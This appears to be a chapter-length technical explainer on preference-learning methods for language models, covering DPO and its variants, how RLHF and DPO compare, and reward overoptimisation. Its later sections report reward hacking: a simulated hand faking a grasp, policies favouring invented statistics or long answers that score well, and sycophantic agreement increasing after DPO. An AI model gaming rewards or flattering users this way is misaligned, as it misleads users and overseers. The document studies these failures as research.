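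KTO's experimental results are stronger than its psychological rationale. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, which discards the information about which response beat which. KTO still matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, mostly with GPT-4 as the judge. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples.

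One possible reason is that KTO gives very little weight to examples whose log ratio is already extreme in either direction, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the comparisons it gets most wrong. KTO's weighting helps if the surprising labels are mistakes, but a label from someone with minority tastes can look just like a mistake, so KTO might discount real disagreement as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn more generally that KTO may underfit complicated data, and conclude that no single loss is best everywhere.

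### Contrastive preference learning for control tasks

DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a robot takes many actions, and its surroundings change after each one. In their work on robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two clips by adding up the reward at each moment. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door. In one clip it walks towards the door, and in the other it walks away, but it doesn't reach the door in either. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so under this assumption people would choose between them at random, whereas almost everyone would actually pick the first.

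*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes instead that people judge *regret*, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. Walking away from the door has high regret even though it doesn't reduce the immediate reward. When trained on human choices, the regret model led to better policies. With unlimited comparisons that follow the model, it also provably identifies the optimal policies, which the summed-reward model doesn't always do.

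*Contrastive preference learning*, a method published in 2024, combines the regret model with DPO's change of variables. It assumes that the best policy earns a small bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions varied. The regret of an action then equals −α times the log of the probability that the best policy gives it. A clip's score is therefore the sum of α log π(action | situation) over its actions, usually with later actions discounted. Training puts the difference between two clips' scores into the logistic function and maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. The method makes a more demanding assumption about annotators, who must have some idea of what a good policy would have done. This is easier when they are judging a robot near a door than when they are judging an unfamiliar machine.

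### Preferred responses can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the preferred response's log ratio minus the rejected response's. The loss falls if the preferred response becomes more likely, but also if both become less likely and the rejected one drops by a larger factor. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 40%, and training lowers the preferred one to 20% and the rejected one to 5%. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The total probability of all other responses rises from 20% to 75%, and the loss doesn't depend on which of them gained.

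Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless when the probability goes to paraphrases of the preferred response, but the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. When they used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

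Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem with one prompt and one-word answers, although earlier researchers had blamed it on large datasets, long responses or limited networks. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They saw similar results with IPO.

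This happens because of how language models represent words. Each word has a vector, and a word becomes more likely as the model's internal state lines up more closely with its vector. A DPO step pushes that state towards the preferred word's vector and away from the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other can cancel the negative meaning they share. The remaining vector may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

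For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the two texts look in the model's internal states, and this score identified the comparisons that caused most of the displacement. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the collapse in refusals, and worked better than the more obvious fix of adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. But a similarity filter may also discard pairs that are useful for learning values. When two answers are alike except for one value-laden sentence, comparing them isolates what annotators care about.

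A network's limited flexibility can also reduce the probability of the best response. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a policy with one adjustable parameter θ and three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so they are equally likely at θ = 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, the policy can fit them only by raising θ, which makes the best response less likely. At β = 1, the best response falls from 33% to 9%, the second-best rises to 67%, and the average reward drops from 1 to about 0.85. This happens even with unlimited data from annotators who follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

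Real networks are much more flexible than this, but they face the same kind of constraint. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to account for reward differences that the network can't express. In their tests on language models, it agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

### Responses missing from the data

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses that annotators compared. Suppose annotators compared the pooled and mixed answers about money, favoured the pooled one 73% of the time and never saw the separate one. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of the pooled answer against the mixed one by 2.7. A policy that gives the mixed answer 58% of the time, the pooled answer 22% and the separate answer 20% achieves this. So does a policy that gives them about 7%, 3% and 90% of the time, even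 though no annotator favoured the separate answer. Kim and colleagues proved more generally that if a policy minimises the loss, rearranging its probability among unseen responses in any way keeps the loss at its minimum. IPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which one of three responses is missing from the comparisons and infinitely many policies minimise IPO's loss.

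Training on comparisons can also change the probabilities of responses that no one has judged, because a language model's responses share parameters. If each response had its own parameters, unseen responses would stay as likely as they were under the reference policy, where training starts. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single comparison, a response similar to the winner also became noticeably more likely. This can be useful, since nobody can compare every paraphrase, but it means that what happens to unjudged responses depends on which responses the network represents as similar.

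DPO can also push the probability of a rarely compared response to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a simulation with three responses and left one pair out of the data. DPO gave a response with no recorded win a probability of zero at every β they tried, while under IPO the probability fell gradually as β got smaller. The simulation involved no language model, but large datasets contain many responses that appear once and lose, and one annotator's choice is weak evidence that no user should ever see such a response.

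The main fix for poor coverage is *online DPO*, which does not assume that comparisons collected before training still represent what the policy produces later. In Kim and colleagues' version, the developer trains on the current comparisons, makes the trained model the new reference policy, collects comparisons of new responses, and repeats. If the policy has drifted towards the separate answer, that answer will appear in the next round and annotators can reject it. But β now limits how far the policy moves only within each round, so the policy can end up far from the original reference after many rounds.

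Collecting human judgements throughout training is slow. Online AI feedback, a 2024 method that *SAIL* describes, instead uses a language model to compare two new responses from the current policy. The developer can collect as many comparisons as their computing resources allow, but the policy may become fitted to the judging model's preferences. New samples can also be used with IPO's loss, which *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) links to finding an equilibrium between competing policies.

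Better coverage doesn't make up for a network that can't represent the best policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case with unlimited data. Online DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to improve it.

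## When the two routes give the same result and when they differ

RLHF fits a separate reward model to people's choices, while DPO fits the policy directly to those choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference sometimes has no effect on the final policy.

Their theorem assumes that the reward model can express the same rewards as the policies' implicit rewards, that the policy network can represent the best policy, and that training finds the exact optimum. The proof first shows that both methods pick the same reward function. Training a reward model picks the reward function that makes the annotators' choices most likely, out of all those the model can express. DPO uses the same criterion to pick among implicit rewards, so if the two sets of rewards are the same, the two picks are too. RLHF then searches for the policy that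 is optimal for this reward. DPO already has that policy, because a policy is by definition optimal for its own implicit reward.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and doesn't require annotators to follow Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example, where annotators split 73 to 27, RLHF at β = 1 produces exactly the same policy as DPO. So switching between RLHF and DPO doesn't by itself change how training handles disagreement.

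Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires a good reference policy. The earlier reference policy strongly favours the mixed answer over the pooled one. If the pooled answer's reward is 1 higher and β = 1, the mixed answer is still 2.6 times as likely after training, even though people like it less and DPO's loss has fallen. They count this as a failure of the equivalence. However, RLHF has exactly the same target policy, so the problem comes from the KL penalty that both methods share. Yang and colleagues' remedy, a constraint that pushes the preferred response above the rejected one, changes that target.

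### Why a reward model can't add information

If the two methods can reach the same policy, it isn't obvious why anyone would train a reward model. This is more puzzling because, by the *data-processing inequality*, nothing computed from a set of data can contain more information about the data's source than the data do. Everything a reward model learns from annotators comes from their comparisons, and some of that information may be lost in training. When the reward model scores new answers from the policy, the scores contain no new human judgements.

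So a perfect learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from learning a reward function first. Real networks are imperfect and may learn more easily from the same information in one form than in another. The argument also applies only when both methods start from the same comparisons. Christiano and colleagues kept asking people to compare new behaviour during training, which added information.

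### When one of the models is too limited

Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when a network can't represent the right answer. They assumed unlimited comparisons from annotators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and measured success by the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence.

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
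| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Same result | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Reward model can't** | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

One example, adapted from their proofs, covers both cases in which one route is clearly better. Suppose responses A and B each have a reward of 2, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each response a third of the time. Suppose also that one of the networks can only give C a score midway between its scores for A and B.

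If the reward model has this limit, RLHF fails to change the policy. Annotators choose A over B half the time, so the fitted rewards of A and B are equal, and C must then have the same reward, which leaves RLHF no reason to favor any response. DPO with a flexible policy, however, reduces the probability of C from 33% to 6% at β = 1.

If the policy is limited instead of the reward model, DPO fails. To fit the annotators' even split, the log ratios of A and B must be equal. This forces C's log ratio to match them, so the policy again stays at the reference whatever β is. RLHF now has an accurate reward and can search for the best policy the network allows. At β = 0.2, that policy gives one of the two good responses almost every time and C less than once in 10,000. Giving up the other good response loses little because the two are equally good.

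When both networks are inadequate, the result depends on whether RLHF's explicit reward function or DPO's implicit one is better. If the two methods can express the same set of rewards, they tie again. Online DPO can then beat both, because its comparisons come from the current policy, so it fits the reward most closely on the responses that policy produces.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy, the reward model, or both by freezing some of their layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak. The models were very small by current standards, but the results match the theory.

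It is less clear which case describes a large language model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only scores a finished answer, while a language model writes one word-piece at a time, so each choice needs to reflect how good the likely continuations are. Whether "pool" is a good next word in the advice to the couple depends on what the reference policy would write after it. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, which might suggest that the reward model is usually the weak part, but the difference in difficulty may be why a fairly small reward model can be good enough to train a much larger policy.

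### How the mix of comparisons can mislead DPO

The example from Gopalan and colleagues in the previous section has an adequate reward model and an inadequate policy. The implicit rewards of the second-best, best and worst responses, up to a shared constant, are βθ, −βθ and 0, where θ is the policy's one parameter. Raising the second-best response above the worst therefore pushes the best response below the worst by the same amount. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 don't fit this pattern for any θ, so DPO has to compromise. Gopalan and colleagues showed that it minimises

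Σ n · KL( true choice probabilities ‖ fitted choice probabilities )

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n is the number of times annotators compared each pair. A pair that annotators compared often counts for more, even if it tells the developer little about which response is best.

In the earlier version of the example, nearly all comparisons were between the second-best response and the worst. Other mixtures of comparisons lead to quite different policies, even with the same annotators, preferences and network. The table gives the results at β = 1 with unlimited data.

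| Training | Best response | Second-best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between second-best and worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between best and second-best | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

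RLHF with an accurate reward can't bring the average reward below its starting point. Training can always leave the policy unchanged with no KL penalty, so it changes the policy only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. DPO has no such guarantee, because fitting people's choices and increasing reward are different goals when the policy can't do both perfectly.

The extra variables in AuxDPO, their remedy, are adjustable numbers added to the implicit reward of each response in the data. If these numbers could take any value, they would explain all the choices by themselves and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore penalises them unless they satisfy

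Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

where δ(y) is the number added to response y and the sum runs over all responses. To a close approximation, adding numbers like these to the true reward wouldn't change which policy RLHF selects, as long as that policy stays near the reference.

In the example, the condition requires δ to be the same for the best and second-best responses but lets it take any value for the worst. The extra numbers can then account for the gap to the worst response, so θ only has to fit the gap between the best and the second-best. AuxDPO reaches the 51% policy in the table with any mixture of comparisons that includes every pair. It falls short of RLHF's 66% because β = 1 lets the policy move far from the reference policy, where the approximation is poor. At β = 10 the two methods nearly agree, with θ at −0.050 for AuxDPO and −0.053 for RLHF.

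AuxDPO also worked well on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgements, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, with scores of 46.6% and 52.0%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of the other tests, which checked whether a model favoured the better of two responses. These experiments compared only direct methods, so they don't show how much AuxDPO narrows the gap between DPO and RLHF in practice.

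### When comparisons are scarce

Developers have a limited number of comparisons, and Shi and colleagues found that having too few can make the two methods give different results even when both networks are adequate. They considered responses of two word-pieces, where the reward for the first piece depends on only k of its d features and k is much smaller than d. Similarly, people choosing a phone may care about only the price and a few other items on a long list of specifications.

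When only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons. With n comparisons, its squared error in predicting reward gaps is at most of order k log d / n, while DPO's is at least of order d / n once n is large enough. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k log d is about 69 and d is 1,000, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. DPO can't benefit from the irrelevant features in the same way because the policy's probability for the first piece of a response has to account for what may come second. That probability combines the reward with everything the reference policy might write next, so it generally depends on all d features.

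The proof is less relevant to practice than it may appear from the formulas. The k log d / n rate requires a method that limits the number of features the reward model can use, which generally takes a very large amount of computation. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order √(k log d / n). Their lower bound on DPO's error applies when n is at least around d², and at that size the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. Developers also don't usually train reward models with either method.

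Some experimental evidence supports the broader claim. When trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer, a separate reward model built on GPT-2 Large learned the preferences more efficiently than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Testing explanations on summaries

The theory identifies several ways RLHF could do better but doesn't establish which of them matters for real language models. Swamy and colleagues investigated this using a standard task, summarising forum posts. They used open Pythia models with 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the summaries.

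The experiment compared learning from a fixed set of comparisons with learning from a reward model, using DPO for both so that a difference in training algorithms couldn't affect the results. In the offline version, DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The reward model and the policy had the same architecture and started from the same trained network, apart from one added layer. By the equivalence theorem, the two versions should have done about equally well.

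The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller portions of the human data. Running the online version after offline DPO improved the policy further, with no new human judgements. The researchers had tuned offline DPO carefully, and a second pass through the data didn't close the gap.

- **Fresh samples are more informative.** A summary from the current policy may be more useful to learn from than an old one. But the label on it comes from a reward model that has seen only the old comparisons, so this doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.
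- **Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference policy.** Earlier work had shown that DPO needs better coverage than online methods for its penalty to work. However, both versions here used the same penalty, and in other studies adding an explicit KL term to DPO had not closed the whole gap.
- **Extra samples make optimisation easier.** Redundant examples can help a learner in the way that filling in more squares helps someone solve a Sudoku. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely changed.
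- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The researchers built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from one model. Online training still improved on offline DPO.
- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** This turned out to be true, but the reward models were also better on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. It therefore leaves open why they learned more from the same data.

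They favoured the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Many tasks are like this. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes much less time than solving it. If people judge summaries by a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn that rule from limited data. The second stage of RLHF then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same comparisons only under complicated rules.

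Swamy and colleagues tested predictions that follow from this explanation. If judging is easy, a small reward model should be enough, and one much smaller than the policy did pick the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size. The advantage of online training should also disappear when writing is as easy as judging. It shrank to about 1 percentage point at most for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, which a model could then simply write out.

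These last two tests are suggestive, but they changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. The two-word test used GPT-4o's preferences instead of people's, and two words leave little room for improvement under any method. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summaries of new posts, so it may have scored summaries of those posts poorly. The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough human comparisons, but the experiments showed no sign of this at the sizes tested.

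### Judging without being able to write

DPO's implicit reward can also be used to judge responses, but it tends to be less accurate than a separate reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that it doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, so this can't explain the difference.

An implicit reward depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how likely it is. If correct answers start with a probability of one in a billion, raising it to three in a billion may be enough to rank them above incorrect ones, though the model will still almost never produce a correct answer. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be extremely hard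 to find. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the language model it was computed from generated no correct routes.

They propose a different reason for the gap: implicit rewards depend too heavily on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar summaries. An implicit reward adds up the log ratios of the particular word-pieces. Training it to favour one way of agreeing can leave the reward for another way unchanged or even lower it, through the same mechanism that made "No" less likely in the earlier example.

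In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time, so training had taught it to prefer disagreement when the wording changed. The difference was less extreme on ordinary chat data, where they tested six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models were more reliable when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

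The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is a counterexample to Swamy and colleagues' claim that fitting an implicit reward amounts to learning to write. But it supports another part of their account, because it produced a model that could judge responses very well but couldn't write a correct one. Such a model still needs to search for responses that it would rate highly, and online training provides that search. The best-supported conclusion is that separate reward models often learn more from a given set of comparisons. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is because judging is simpler and how much is because of the way DPO represents rewards.

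### From competing methods to a shared pipeline

Early comparisons of the two approaches gave conflicting results. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that it could beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that comparison was fairly weak. They also report two findings from 2024: Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO consistently outperformed DPO on benchmarks, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could win with a good reward model. We would expect these results from the four cases. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning has more potential than offline DPO, because it trains on the model's own new responses and a separate reward model can generalise to them.

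The choice of algorithm seems to matter less once both methods use new responses. *Reinforcement Learning* summarises an experiment in which online DPO performed about as well as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against each other. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that average scores after DPO, GRPO and PPO were within 0.25 points of each other on each of three small models. This is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because the training barely changed the scores. For example, SmolLM-3B scored 4.84 before preference training, 4.70 after DPO and 4.94 after PPO.

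In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Recent reports on open models describe using both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 trained each model to imitate good answers, then applied DPO, and then used reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026), a developer's report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes training it to imitate a stronger model, then a short DPO stage, then several rounds of reinforcement learning with brief imitation stages in between. *WildTrace* (2026) calls imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning the three typical parts of a modern recipe. These sources don't establish what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google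 do for their strongest models.

After DPO, the final training stage for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* rather than RLHF. A program checks the model's output, for example whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, so this stage needs no reward model or human comparisons. It suits tasks with a right answer, but no program can check whether a couple should pool their money. For questions like that, the preferences that shape the model come mainly from the DPO stage.

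Much of the data in that stage doesn't come from people either. For OLMo 3, the developers made 125,000 pairs by taking one response from a model with 32 billion parameters and another from a model with 0.6 billion, and labelling the larger model's response as preferred without anyone comparing the two. This assumes that whatever distinguishes a larger model's answers is an improvement, which isn't always true. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the rate of *sycophantic agreement*, meaning agreement with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. It rose less when the researchers ran DPO only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

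## Reward misspecification and what optimisation does to it

The developers of OLMo 3 presumably didn't want sycophantic agreement, but training the model on preference labels made it more common. This is *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the reward that training optimises and what people value. It has four main sources: a wrong assumption about how people choose, a reward function that can't represent what they care about, an unrepresentative sample, and judgements that measure something other than quality.

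### Four sources of error

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes become very rare when one response is much better than another. Real annotators also get tired and click at random. Suppose they do so in one comparison in ten, the rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula, and otherwise follow Bradley–Terry. A response whose reward is 3 higher than its rival's then wins 91% of the time, and one whose reward is 8 higher wins 95%. A developer who fits plain Bradley–Terry to these win rates gets reward gaps of 2.3 and 2.9 instead of 3 and 8. So if a clumsy paragraph caused the first gap and a dangerous error about a medicine caused the second, the fitted rewards make the two flaws look almost equally bad. More comparisons from the same annotators would only estimate the wrong gaps more precisely.

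A reward function may also be too limited to represent what people value. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example that fits the couple's question about money. Suppose the only information a reward model has about an answer is whether it recommends a joint account. The pooled and mixed answers both recommend one, so the model has to give them the same reward and predict that people will split evenly between them. If two thirds of people prefer the mixed answer, the prediction stays wrong however much data the developer collects. A more detailed representation would separate the two answers, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose contradictions between people who disagree. On datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often got the best fit with an intermediate amount of detail. Their theory also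 covers DPO.

The data may come from the wrong people. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic mostly let their annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues object that this leaves ethical standards to whoever happens to be doing the work. They also warn that training could reduce hate speech in Western contexts and do much less elsewhere. They didn't measure this, but it could plausibly happen if few annotators recognise a slur from another country.

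The sample of responses can be unrepresentative too. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are too long for anyone to want to read. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report that OpenAI's policies sometimes produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

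Finally, the judgements may reflect something other than quality. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, without grasping it, because people rewarded what they saw. A perfect model of their choices would have rewarded the same behaviour, as would a model trained on ten times as many choices. Written answers can cause the same problem, because annotators often can't check whether an answer is true, and they judge advice before anyone has followed it.

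### Why small errors matter

A reward model can be accurate on almost all the responses the reference policy generates and still produce a bad policy. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so a response whose high score is a mistake gets the same boost as one that deserves that score.

Suppose the reference policy answers the couple's question well 20% of the time, with a true reward of 1, and gives a dull answer, worth 0, 79.9% of the time. One time in a thousand it supports its advice with invented statistics, which has a true reward of −3. The reward model scores the good and dull answers correctly but gives the invented statistics a 5. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.008. These are the best policies for that reward model:

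| Policy | Share with invented statistics | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 1.1% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| β = 1 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.5 | 91% | 4.59 | −2.66 |

At β = 2, training helps a little, because it finds more of the good answers and few of the bad ones. As β falls further, the score keeps rising but the true reward falls sharply. This overoptimisation is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

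Not every kind of error has this effect. If each score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true reward of a response with score *s* is

s · Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a response that scores 3 is worth 2.4 on average. Choosing high scorers is then disappointing but never harmful, because the expected true reward always rises with the score. As Gao and colleagues point out, a true reward that rises and then falls must have some other cause. They mostly blame responses unlike those in the training data, for which the reward model's errors can be much larger. The invented statistics have the same effect in the example: the error is rare and very large.

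Testing a reward model on typical responses isn't enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites two theoretical results that support this. Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy can fail even when it is trained on a reward estimate that converges to the true reward as comparisons accumulate. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic version of the estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that, apart from trivial cases, raising a proxy reward is guaranteed not to lower the true reward only if both rank all policies in the same order. A reward learned from a limited sample will almost never meet that condition.

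### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires many judgements of quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

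They optimised using reinforcement learning, usually with no KL penalty, and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the network, but it changes the distribution of responses. The KL divergence of that distribution from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The gains in gold score closely followed two curves:

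best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at the start, and *b* measures how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. Any policy beyond that point is worse than one with no optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Its formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where it would give an infinite slope. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

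Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, *a* barely changed with reward model size while *b* fell smoothly as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly made the score harder to exploit. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data substantially improved the final gold score, while going through the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule relating the amount of data to *a* and *b*.

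Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best the policy can do is pick the finest of the relevant responses among those 2M, and the maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 log N). The KL limit matters because picking the best of N equally likely responses takes a divergence of log N. Beyond roughly log(pM), the policy has used all the information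 in the comparisons, and moving further only increases the risk of exploiting errors.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 38%.

The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, training proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The same form fitted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the network itself.

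In both studies, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. The curves therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the judgements it learned from, but not any gap between those judgements and what people value. If the annotators' approval had been the gold standard for the robotic hand, its curve could have risen steadily even if the hand never touched the ball.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

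DPO has no reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it therefore avoids these problems on the forum-summary task. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC, each at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

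All three methods overoptimised. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then dropped. Many of the runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape isn't settled. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated least, as its designers had predicted, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

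Part of the explanation is that DPO's loss does not determine the probabilities of responses that annotators never compared, as the earlier example with the separate answer showed, so the policy can drift towards them. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial task with a single comparison, where all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. In RLHF, a reward model's mistake about an unfamiliar response does damage only if the policy produces that response during training. DPO uses the same network for the implicit reward and the policy, so any mistake in the reward is also a mistake in the policy.

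Reliance on length was a sign of overoptimisation here as well. The less capable the model, the more closely its implicit reward tracked the number of words in a response. But correcting for length didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies were also exploiting other features.

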